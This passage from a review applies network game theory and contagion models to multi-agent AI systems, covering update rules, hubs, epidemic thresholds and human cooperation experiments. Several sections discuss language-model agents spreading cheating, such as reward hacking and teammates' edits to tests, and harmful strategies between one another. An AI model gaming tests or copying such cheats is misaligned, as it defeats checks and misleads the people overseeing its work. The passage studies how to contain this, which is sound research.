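In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, with R = 1 and P = 0, and ran each of the resulting 1,681 games 100 times with 10,000 agents. Their results largely settled whether the order of updating matters. For most update rules it made little difference. Under Nowak and May's rule it mattered mainly in one corner of the snowdrift games, with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Huberman and Glance's example came from that corner. Their result was right for that game, but they were wrong to treat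 it as a general problem with spatial cooperation. These results suggest that an operator would seldom change the outcome by replacing agents one by one instead of in a nightly batch.

### Why a lattice can hurt in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove, cooperating alone is better than mutual defection, so some cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often reduces the share of cooperators, although one might expect it to help them.

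With R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 2 − T. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, the share was above 2 − T only when T was low, and it was below 2 − T at medium and high T.

When T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, 40 percent of a well-mixed population cooperates. On the lattice, an agent with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5 by cooperating and 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 by defecting. With four cooperating neighbours, it earns 5.6 by cooperating and 6.4 by defecting. An agent earns more by cooperating only when fewer than 40 percent of its neighbours cooperate, so its better choice is the opposite of what most of its neighbours do.

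Roca and colleagues describe how cooperators begin to form clusters, but the defectors around them gain more from this than the cooperators do. Cooperators at the edge then switch to defection, and the cluster falls apart before it can grow. Cooperation and defection come into balance where the local share of cooperators is 40 percent. Because cooperators are bunched together, their share across the whole lattice is lower.

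The same bunching helps cooperation in a stag hunt. A player in this game does better by cooperating once enough neighbours cooperate, so a patch that happens to start with many cooperators converts the defectors around it.

### How much depends on the update rule

The payoffs do not fully account for Hauert and Doebeli's result. Killingback and Doebeli had reported in 1996 that a lattice increases cooperation in the hawk-dove game. Nowak and May's payoffs, with S = P = 0, lie on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, which is why *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls their game a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs change gradually across that border, so it would be odd if clusters of cooperators grew on one side and shrank on the other.

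The studies differed in their update rules. Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, had each agent copy its best-scoring neighbour. Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, under which an agent picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) compares the two rules on the same lattice. When agents in the snowdrift game copy their best-scoring neighbour, the lattice raises cooperation until T reaches about 1.7. Under the replicator rule, the lattice starts to reduce cooperation when T reaches about 1.15.

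The table summarises what Roca and colleagues and *Evolutionary game theory* report for lattices with eight neighbours, compared with a well-mixed population.

| How an agent updates | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the best scorer nearby | Clearly more cooperation | Almost full cooperation | More cooperation in most games |
| Copies a random neighbour that did better (replicator rule) | Almost no effect | Much more cooperation | Less cooperation |
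| Copies itself or a neighbour in proportion to payoff | Almost no effect | Somewhat more cooperation | Little effect |
| Chooses the best reply to its neighbours' last actions | No effect | More if under half cooperate at the start, less if over half | Almost no effect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to cheating for private gain, the lattice substantially helps cooperators only if agents copy the best scorer. *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) reaches the same conclusion. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) cites earlier simulations in which cooperation fell steadily as the rule moved from strictly copying the best scorer towards weighted random copying.

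Chance matters because random copying makes the edges of clusters ragged. Along a straight edge, when agents do not play themselves, a cooperator earns 5 + 3S and the defector facing it earns 3T. If T − S is below 5/3, the cooperators win everywhere along the edge at once, and the edge moves forward as a line. A two-by-three block of cooperators is then enough to convert the whole lattice, so the initial share of cooperators hardly matters. EvoLudo's online tutorial *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes* points out that clusters that expand along straight boundaries can be invaded at corners and along ragged boundaries.

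The last row of the table may be the most relevant to language models. An agent that reads the payoffs and works out its best reply will defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma whatever its neighbours do, so no arrangement of links can sustain cooperation among such agents.

### Triangles and shortcuts

A lattice limits each agent to a few neighbours, and it may also connect those neighbours to each other. Roca and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing lattices with random networks of the same degree. A square lattice with four neighbours per agent contains no triangles and gave much the same results as a random network. Lattices with six and eight neighbours have clustering coefficients of 0.4 and about 0.43 respectively, and they had a much stronger effect.

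In a stag hunt, triangles help cooperation spread because a newly converted cooperator is already linked to some of the cooperators around the agent it copied. It therefore earns well from the start and can convert others. High clustering alone is not enough. *Evolutionary game theory* notes that complete groups joined by a few links behave much like a lattice without triangles. The triangles must overlap across the whole network, and they do not when tightly knit teams are connected only through one liaison each.

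When Roca and colleagues created small-world shortcuts by randomly rewiring about 1 percent of a lattice's links, keeping every agent's degree the same, clusters spread faster, but the final level of cooperation stayed almost the same under all four copying rules they tried. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that many long-range links stop cooperators from forming compact clusters, which makes it easier for defectors to invade when cooperating with a defector carries a loss (S < 0). In these models, a few links between close-knit groups of agents would lead to about the same level of cooperation, but sooner.

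### Why cooperating hubs win, and when they stop winning

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco placed agents on scale-free networks and reported much higher levels of cooperation than any lattice had produced. Most agents cooperated across the whole range of payoffs tested, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

Their agents compared total payoffs, which gives hubs a large advantage. Suppose T = 1.5, S = P = 0, and two hubs have 50 neighbours each, half of whom cooperate. A cooperating hub earns 25 and a defecting hub 37.5. An ordinary agent with four neighbours can earn at most 6, so the neighbours of both hubs tend to copy their hub. Once they have, the cooperating hub earns 50 and the defecting hub earns nothing. If the two hubs are linked, the defector will eventually compare payoffs with the cooperator and switch, and its neighbours will then copy it.

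*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) describes a run with T = 1.5 in which the last defecting hub became a cooperator after about 16,000 steps. Cooperation across the network rose sharply soon afterwards.

Links between hubs greatly help cooperation. Santos and colleagues compared two sets of scale-free networks with the same numbers of links per agent. In one set the links were random, and in the other the hubs were mostly connected to one another, as happens when newcomers to a growing network attach to well-connected members. Cooperators did better in the second set, where they eliminated defectors from every snowdrift game. In both sets, a loss from cooperating with a defector still seriously hindered cooperation.

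The hubs' advantage depends on adding up payoffs over all links. If agents compare their average payoff per link instead, a cooperating hub can never score more than 1, while a defector with only cooperating neighbours scores 1.5. Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from totals to averages. Cooperators dominated for every T up to 2 when payoffs were totalled, but with pure averages they had nearly vanished once T passed 1.2, about the same as on a regular network. When payoffs were almost fully averaged, cooperators still held the hubs most of the time, but defectors took the hubs over so often that cooperation could not spread from them.

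*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) adds that as the average number of links rises, cooperation falls when agents compare totals and rises when they compare averages, so the gap between the two methods narrows.

A cost for keeping each link also removes the advantage. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, charged every agent a cost h per link per round, on networks of 5,000 agents with eight links on average. On a regular network the charge changed nothing, since everyone paid the same. On scale-free networks it hit the hubs hardest:

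| Cost per link (mutual cooperation pays 1) | Result on scale-free networks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs earn most, and cooperation spreads from them |
| 0.3 | More cooperation than on a regular network only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | More cooperation only for T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | No advantage left |
| About 2 or more | Agents with few links lose least, and the hubs copy them |

For AI agents, the choice between total and average payoffs is a choice about how to score them. Ranking agents by the number of tasks they complete favours those that handle the most traffic. Ranking by success rate removes that bias, and deducting points for the tokens each contact uses may reverse it. Under any of these schemes, other agents follow the hubs only if they copy higher scorers. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation* found that the benefit of scale-free networks for cooperation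 depends strongly on how agents update their strategies, and *Evolutionary game theory* reports that it disappears when agents choose best replies. Experimenters have since tested the prediction about hubs on people.

### Cutting links to defectors

All these networks stay fixed, so a cooperator can't escape a neighbour that exploits it. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts) lets agents change their links as well as their behaviour. An agent dissatisfied with a defecting partner can try to redirect the link to one of that partner's other neighbours. The outcome depends on W, which is how fast agents change links relative to how fast they change behaviour.

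Losing partners reduces a defector's payoff more than a change of neighbours reduces a cooperator's. With R = 1 and T = 1.5, a defector with four cooperating partners earns 6 and is likely to attract imitators. If three of those partners leave before anyone copies it, it earns 1.5, less than the 2 a cooperator earns from two cooperating partners. When agents rewire too slowly, defection spreads before the defector's partners leave.

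Santos and colleagues found that on networks with many links per agent, unequal degree alone could not sustain cooperation; agents also had to be able to adjust their links. This rewiring produced hubs, and differences in degree were greatest when W reached the critical value at which cooperation took hold. The result matters for AI agents because fixed networks help cooperation least in densely linked groups, and software can often drop a partner easily. Applying it to AI agents assumes that an agent can tell which partner defected and is allowed to leave.

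### From simulated agents to real ones

A simulation can also mislead if it stops too early. Hauert surveyed the same kinds of games earlier and concluded that the effect of a lattice was almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues point out that those runs lasted 48 rounds, while populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle. Masuda had the same problem at high link costs. After 5,000 generations about half the agents were still cooperating, but only because half had cooperated at the start and agents with few links kept their original behaviour, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations.

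Simulations that run long enough can show that a mechanism works under a stated rule. Nowak and May's lattice simulations show that cooperation can survive among agents that have no memory and cannot punish anyone, solely because of their positions on the lattice. They cannot show whether a given language-model agent copies the best scorer, works out a best reply or repeats whatever it last read, and those differences can determine whether the network has any effect. Roca and colleagues doubted that general laws would emerge and recommended modelling the particular game, update rule and network of each case. A developer usually knows the network and can often estimate the payoffs, but has to observe the agents to learn their update rule.

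## Mathematical models of behaviour that spreads by exposure

If agents cheat simply because they have seen a teammate cheat, the payoffs b and c no longer matter, and models of infectious disease fit better than models of selection. In these models, the transmission rate, β, is the chance per round that a cheating agent converts an honest agent that can see its work. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance per round that a cheating agent returns to honest work, perhaps because a reviewer corrects it or an operator clears its context. The ratio β/δ is the effective spreading rate. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026), following Chakrabarti and colleagues, defines a network's epidemic threshold as the value of this ratio below which an outbreak dies out exponentially and above which it persists.

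Cheating spreads if β/δ exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the message graph. Let x be the small probability that a given agent is cheating. Each round, x rises by β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities and falls by δx. On any connected network, there is one pattern of probabilities in which every agent's neighbours' values add up to λ times the agent's own. In this pattern, cheating grows at a rate of βλ − δ, which is positive when β/δ > 1/λ. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that λ can't exceed the highest degree in the network, which is why hubs can make outbreaks easier to sustain. According to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), λ is the only property of the network that affects the threshold in the published disease models, including those with temporary immunity, and the threshold differs between models only by a constant.

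### What 16 agents can tolerate

On a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so λ = 2. In a complete network of 16 agents, λ = 15. In a star with 15 workers, the pattern makes the hub √15 times as likely to cheat as each worker, which gives λ = √15, or about 3.9. The last column of the table below assumes that an agent keeps cheating for ten rounds on average (δ = 0.1).

| Network of 16 agents | λ | Threshold for β/δ | Highest β before cheating can persist |
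|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Star | 3.9 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| Square lattice with opposite edges joined | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Complete | 15 | 0.067 | 0.67% |

If β is 2 percent, cheating dies out on the ring, the star and the lattice, but in the complete network it settles at about two thirds of the agents. The star has slightly fewer links than the ring, yet cheating can persist on it at about half the transmission rate the ring requires, because the hub repeatedly picks up cheating from its workers and passes it back to them. In a one-way pipeline, λ is zero because no route leads back to an earlier agent. Cheating can still pass down the pipeline through every agent, but it can't circulate.

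Cheating can fail to spread even when β/δ is above 1/λ, so the threshold is more reliable for ruling out an outbreak than for predicting one. On a long ring, a block of cheaters gains an agent at each end at rate β, and the agent at that end recovers at rate δ. The block can't keep growing unless β/δ exceeds 1, which is twice the threshold in the table. The formula overestimates the spread here because it counts both neighbours of a new cheater as possible converts, although one of them is usually the agent it caught the behaviour from.

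The gap is wider still if agents that drop a cheat never take it up again. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that the expected size of an outbreak on a ring is then the same regardless of the ring's size. If each cheater has a single 60 percent chance of converting each neighbour, the outbreak averages four agents, even though the threshold formula predicts spread. Stars have no sharp threshold in this case either.

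### Same degree, different speed

When every agent has k neighbours, λ = k, however the links are arranged. A square lattice and a random network with four neighbours per agent therefore have the same threshold of 1/4. But the threshold describes only the start of an outbreak, when almost every agent a cheater meets is still honest.

If every exposed agent adopts the cheat and none recovers, a single cheater converts 60 others in five steps on a large lattice and 484 on a large random network. Agents on the lattice share many neighbours, so most exposures reach agents that are already cheating. Above the threshold, a cheat will usually spread faster and further on the random network, so a reviewer has less time to catch it.

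The number of links also affects speed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated agents that try to agree on a word, using response probabilities extracted from four language models. For one of the models, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long in a random network where each agent had four neighbours as in a complete network. When each agent had 16 neighbours, it never took more than 1.8 times as long. So 12 more links per agent can remove most of the delay caused by a sparse network.

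### When one exposure is not enough

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which an agent can catch from one source, from complex contagions, which require at least two. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If one exposure to a cheater has a 20 percent chance of spreading cheating, five exposures to the same cheater have a 67 percent chance, and the contagion is still simple. In a complex contagion, exposure to that cheater alone would have no effect, however often it was repeated.

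Centola and Macy argue that people often want confirmation from several others before doing something costly, risky or controversial. The behaviour may be worthwhile only if others join in, it may not seem credible or legitimate until several people have adopted it, or people may get caught up in a crowd's excitement. Credibility and legitimacy could matter to a language model too. An agent might dismiss one teammate's edit to a test as a mistake but take edits by three teammates as the project's normal practice.

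Clustering slows a simple contagion because more exposures reach agents that already cheat, but it can help a complex contagion spread. Suppose each agent in a large ring is linked to the two nearest agents on each side and cheats once at least two of its neighbours do. If agents 1 and 2 start cheating, agent 3 sees both and joins them. Agent 4 then sees agents 2 and 3 cheating and joins too, and cheating spreads in this way around the whole ring.

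If the link between agents 2 and 4 is replaced with one between agents 2 and 50, agent 50 sees only one cheater and stays honest. Agents 4 and 5 now each see only one cheater, agent 3, so the cheat can spread only in the other direction. A second break on that side would contain it. If one exposure were enough, the new link would start another outbreak around agent 50. Centola and Macy conclude that a complex contagion needs wide bridges, meaning several links side by side between one part of the network and the next.

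This result depends on how strictly agents require a second source. Eckles and colleagues (*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, 2018) found that long links speed up even threshold behaviours once agents occasionally adopt below the threshold. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, 2024) varied both the chance of adoption per exposure before an agent reaches its threshold and the higher chance afterwards. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by 5 percent or more in only 22 percent of cases.

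One of their set-ups shows the trade-off. Each agent has six neighbours, three linked agents start as adopters, and the chance of conversion per adopter is higher from the third adopter onwards. On a random network, the three starting agents reach 14 others, almost all of whom see one adopter. On a clustered ring they reach only six, but two of the six see all three adopters. If the lower chance is 5 percent and the higher is 90 percent, the first step converts an average of 0.7 agents on the random network and 2.1 on the ring. At 30 and 80 percent, the random network converts more, with 4.2 against 3.4.

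It is unclear which case applies to language models. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked two small models whether they accepted a weather forecast that some of their ten peers had accepted. The chance of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers had accepted and then rising steeply. In simulated networks of 30 agents, the forecast reached 67 percent of agents on clustered networks and 43 percent on random ones. However, the prompt told agents to tend to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" did, which may have produced much of the threshold.

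Cheating on code looks closer to a simple contagion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that one accepted cheat was enough to make most agents cheat. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in random networks and 26 percent in clustered ones, though the experiment had little power to detect this difference. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) also reports that language models had lower adoption thresholds than people in the same choice experiments.

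### Groups that block a behaviour

An agent that weighs cheating neighbours against honest ones is better described by a threshold on the share of its neighbours that cheat than by a fixed number of them. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) models agents that adopt a behaviour once at least a share q of their neighbours have. A group with no adopters blocks the behaviour if every member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group, because each member then has less than a share q outside it and nobody can be the first to switch. Conversely, if the behaviour stops spreading before everyone has adopted it, each remaining non-adopter has less than a share q of adopting neighbours, so the non-adopters form a blocking group.

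In Morris's model, the payoffs determine the threshold q. In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, an agent with a share y of defecting neighbours earns 4(1 − y) per neighbour by cooperating and 3(1 − y) + 2y by defecting. Defecting is at least as good once y reaches 1/3, so q = 1/3. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply, q is zero and no group can block defection. The blocking condition is useful for stag hunts, for conditional cooperators, and for agents that copy behaviour common among their neighbours.

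With q = 1/3, every member of a blocking group must have more than two thirds of its links inside the group. Suppose five agents are all linked to one another and each has one outside contact. Four of each agent's five links, or 80 percent, are inside the group, so the group stays honest even if everyone outside defects.

A single member with extra outside contacts can undo the protection for the whole team. If one member, the team's liaison, has two more outside contacts than the others, only four of its seven links, or 57 percent, are inside the team. The liaison defects if its three outside contacts do. Each of the other four members then has two defectors among its five neighbours, the liaison and its own outside contact, and defects as well.

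Morris also calculated the highest q at which a behaviour can spread from a finite group to an entire infinite network:

| Network | Highest q that allows full spread |
|---|---|
| Line | 1/2 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 1/4 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
| Row of five-agent teams, each member linked to one agent in each adjacent team | 1/6 |
| Hierarchy, five subordinates per agent | 1/6 |

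No network lets a behaviour spread to every agent if its threshold, the share of neighbours who must adopt it before an agent does, is above 1/2. Morris shows that a network allows full spread at thresholds close to this limit if its links are sufficiently uniform and the number of agents within n steps grows slower than exponentially. The same slow growth limits how fast a simple contagion spreads on a lattice. A hierarchy, by contrast, spreads a simple contagion quickly but stops any behaviour with a threshold above one in six.

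### Thresholds for language-model networks

Several papers from 2026 apply disease models to networks of language-model agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an agent starts a harmful strategy unprompted from how readily other agents adopt it. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such a strategy, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one start in 10,000 independent decisions. How far the strategy then spreads depends on the reproduction number, the average number of agents that one affected agent converts before it recovers. At 0.5, an outbreak affects two agents on average, including the first, and at 0.9 it affects ten. Above 1, it may spread to much of the population.

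Cutting links lowers this number, but agents use links to check one another's answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask whether a network can have enough links for this checking and few enough to stop a false claim from spreading. In their model, an agent that receives the claim either adopts it and passes it on, or rejects it. Agents can also correct themselves later and then forget the correction. The reproduction number is aτλ, where a is the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim and τ is the expected exposure over each link while the sender is still spreading it.

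To model checking, each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and its neighbours' answers. With 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time, reaching 90 percent accuracy takes at least 16 neighbours. If every agent has k neighbours, the false claim fails to take off when k is below 1/(aτ). Niu and colleagues set τ = 0.12:

| Share of exposed agents that adopt (a) | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours allowed by error control |
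|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 or more | Any number |
| 1/3 | 16 or more | Up to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 or more | Up to 12, so no network satisfies both |

In the vote calculation, agents make mistakes independently. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, so extra links probably improve accuracy less than calculated, and the workable range may be narrower or may not exist.

The result also changes if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Adding a neighbour then weakens the sender's other links, and the reproduction number is the same for all networks. This assumption may fit agents that send private messages on a limited token budget. It does not fit a shared record, where one entry reaches every reader at full strength, unless each agent reads only a few entries.

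Niu and colleagues tested the model on six agents running grok-4.3, giving one of them a false claim. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 in a complete network, which is one third of the exposed neighbours in each case. But the prompt stated how reliable each source was, and grok-4.3 followed those figures in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had private information less reliable than a neighbour's report, so on average a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim. The experiment confirms that adoptions increase in proportion to the number of neighbours exposed, but its design fixed the adoption rate.

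### Are the rates constant?

Other evidence suggests that transmission rates vary a great deal and can differ between pairs of agents and between the two directions of one link. In *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), agents passed on preferences about how to judge answers, and one of three agents influenced the others about 1.6 times as strongly as the weakest did. Liu reports a largest eigenvalue of 1.39 and concludes that preferences would cascade through a fully connected group. That conclusion looks doubtful, because coefficients averaging 0.2 between three agents give an eigenvalue of only about 0.4. The extra 1 presumably comes from counting each agent's influence on itself, in which case any positive influence between agents would put the eigenvalue above the cascade threshold of 1.

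The rate also depends on the context in which agents see the behaviour. Vaid found that labels and warnings changed how often agents copied the same cheat. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to ideas designed to spread between them. For an operator, adding such warnings may be an easier way to lower β than redesigning the network.

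Agents may become easier or harder to convert as they interact. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave models personality questionnaires before and after five rounds of social dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on antisocial traits afterwards, while Qwen2.5-72B scored lower on most of them. Questionnaire scores are only indirect evidence about cheating, but they suggest a conversion rate measured at the start of a task may be wrong by the end.

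The threshold formula also treats neighbours' behaviour as independent, although neighbours that interact repeatedly become alike. Passaro and colleagues found a case in which agents failed to agree on a word when any agent could meet any other, but agreed on a sparse network with lasting links. The agreement depended on those links lasting, so a model that includes only each agent's degree would not predict it.

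Recovery may be the weakest assumption for agents that share a repository. If a cheating agent reforms but its code stays where others can read it, the code continues to spread the cheat. δ is then the rate at which someone removes bad entries. If nobody removes them, δ is zero and every ring, star or complete network is above its threshold. The layout then affects only how long the cheat takes to reach every susceptible agent.

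### Tight groups protect defectors too

Clustering can help cooperators through network reciprocity, and Morris's condition shows how it can shield them from defection outside their group. But it can also shield a group of defectors from cooperation outside. In the stag hunt above, an agent keeps defecting as long as at least a third of its neighbours defect. A defecting group can therefore sustain itself if each member has at least a third of its links within the group, while a cooperating group needs more than two thirds.

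In the earlier example of a team of five with one outside contact each, suppose two members defect whatever the others do. The other three each have two defectors among their five neighbours, or 40 percent, so they defect too. If an operator then replaces the two original defectors with honest agents, the remaining three keep defecting because each still has two defecting neighbours. The replacements each have three, so they also defect, even if all the outside contacts are honest. To be sure of restoring cooperation, the operator would have to replace four of the five at once.

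Banerjee and Moghaddas saw a similar effect in their simulations. They kept adding agents that never gave up a claim until the whole population accepted it, then gradually removed that pressure. The population continued to accept the claim after the pressure was gone.

Close-knit teams therefore contain defection best when it starts in a few known places. If it can start inside any team, for example because every agent runs on a model that sometimes defects unprompted, the links within a team that protect it from outside defectors also prevent honest outsiders from correcting it.

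## Experiments with people on fixed networks

In simulations, the effect of a network on cooperation depends heavily on the update rule. Experimenters can't assign people an update rule, so they can only place them on a network, pay them according to their results and observe what they do. In most such experiments, cooperation started high and then fell by about the same amount on every network. The main exception is a set of experiments in which players had few neighbours and cooperation produced large benefits.

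The usual control is to reshuffle the players every round. Each player keeps the same number of neighbours, but clusters of cooperators cannot last and nobody can reciprocate what a neighbour did in the previous round.

### Lattices of 16 and 169 people

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. For each pair of neighbours, two cooperators earned €0.30 each, two defectors earned €0.10 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned €0.40 while the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3, plus a constant €0.10 per neighbour. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten groups changed neighbours every round. Cooperation started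 at 70.0 percent in the fixed groups and 70.6 percent in the shuffled ones. It then declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

Traulsen and colleagues attributed this to how often people changed their behaviour for no visible reason. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 28 percent of the time, which would soon break up a cluster, though this rate comes from only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time, across 1,400 cases.

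*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) objected that 25 rounds were too few. In one of its simulations, payoffs fell quickly at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds, so it recommended running experiments for at least 60.

A longer experiment found no lasting recovery in cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Players earned 7 cents from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a defector. With fixed neighbours, cooperation began above 50 percent and levelled off after about 25 of the 47 rounds. Cooperation then stayed around 20 percent through 60 rounds with shuffled positions. When the same people returned to fixed positions for another 58 rounds, it restarted at 32 percent but soon fell back to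 roughly the level seen with shuffled positions.

Grujić and colleagues also simulated their lattice with agents that copied the best scorer. Cooperation ended at zero or close to 100 percent, depending on the starting arrangement, and never near the level that people reached. More than 70 percent of the players' choices matched the action of their best-scoring neighbour, but many matches occur by chance when there are only two actions, and randomly reassigning the players' positions produced about as many.

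### Networks with hubs and networks with triangles

The simulations predicted that hubs would make cooperation much more common on scale-free networks than on lattices. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this on 1,229 high-school students. They placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. Over 51 rounds, cooperation on both networks dropped from about 60 percent to 40 percent, then declined slowly to about 30 percent. Students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as those with few, although there were too few hubs to measure their behaviour precisely.

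The experiment differed from the simulations in which hubs do well, because the students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link rather than in total. Showing totals might not have changed much, however, because the payoff differences the students saw did not predict what they did next.

The fixed networks may have raised cooperation slightly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the experiment with language models, gives the human averages over all rounds. Students cooperated 36.8 percent of the time on the fixed lattice and 29.2 percent when shuffled. On the network with hubs, the figures were 40.5 and 32.2 percent. The same students played both treatments in sequence, so learning could account for some or all of the roughly eight-point gap.

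In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) varied clustering while giving every player five neighbours. Groups of 24 people played online on five networks, which ranged from four separate cliques (clustering of 1) to a random network (0.09). In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to every neighbour. Contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks and did not differ significantly between them in any round. But Suri and Watts ran each network only three to eight times, so they could have missed a small effect.

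A second series of games helps explain why clustering made no difference. Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players with planted agents, simple programs that contributed everything or nothing in every round. Almost every person had exactly one planted agent as a neighbour. People contributed more beside a planted cooperator and less beside a planted defector, but these effects were no stronger in the clustered networks. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but they reinforced low contributions as much as high ones.

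### Cooperation that depends on one's own last move

Most players in these experiments were what Grujić and colleagues called "moody" conditional cooperators, whose response to their neighbours depended on their own last move. Grujić and colleagues found that people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. In the final part of their experiment, the chance of cooperating again was above 50 percent once three or more of the eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected seldom switched to cooperation, and were if anything slightly less likely to do so when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In that final part, 91 of the 169 players were moody conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated.

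Network reciprocity needs defectors at the edge of a cooperating cluster to notice that the cooperators are doing well and join them, but moody defectors are no more likely to switch when they see several cooperators. Cooperators at the edge see several defectors, which makes them more likely to defect, and once they have defected they tend to continue. The cluster therefore loses members at its edge and rarely gains any. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports such short-lived clusters on a grid where players could also move.

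A simple calculation shows why the shape of the network then matters so little. Suppose a player who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.35 + 0.4x, where x is the share of its neighbours that cooperated, and a player who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.15. These numbers are illustrative but roughly match the behaviour that Grujić and colleagues recorded. If cooperators are scattered at random, x is on average just the overall share of cooperators, c, on any network. The share in the next round is

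c(0.35 + 0.4c) + 0.15(1 − c)

Starting from 60 percent, cooperation falls to 41 percent, then 30, then 25, and settles at 21. The number of neighbours does not appear in the formula. Clustering would give cooperators a larger share of cooperating neighbours, but the effect would be small. If that share were always ten percentage points above average, cooperation would settle at 22 percent instead of 21.

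*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had reached the same conclusion in simulations that mixed moody players with steady cooperators and defectors. In these simulations, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this prediction with their 1,229 students and found moody behaviour on both networks.

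Later reanalyses agree that the network had little effect but differ on why. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the 400 students' data and found that people revised their choices in a consistent way whether their neighbours were fixed or shuffled. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the 1,229 students' choices with a model in which people weigh their own gain against doing what others do. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) instead favours reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever has recently paid them well. If that is right, people respond to their own payoffs rather than their neighbours', and making cooperation more rewarding could change their behaviour.

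These results apply best to AI agents that react to what their neighbours did. An operator who compares agents' scores and copies the best agent's settings uses the payoff information that these players ignored, so the theory of payoff-based copying may describe that operator better than it describes people.

### Stable cooperation when b/c > k

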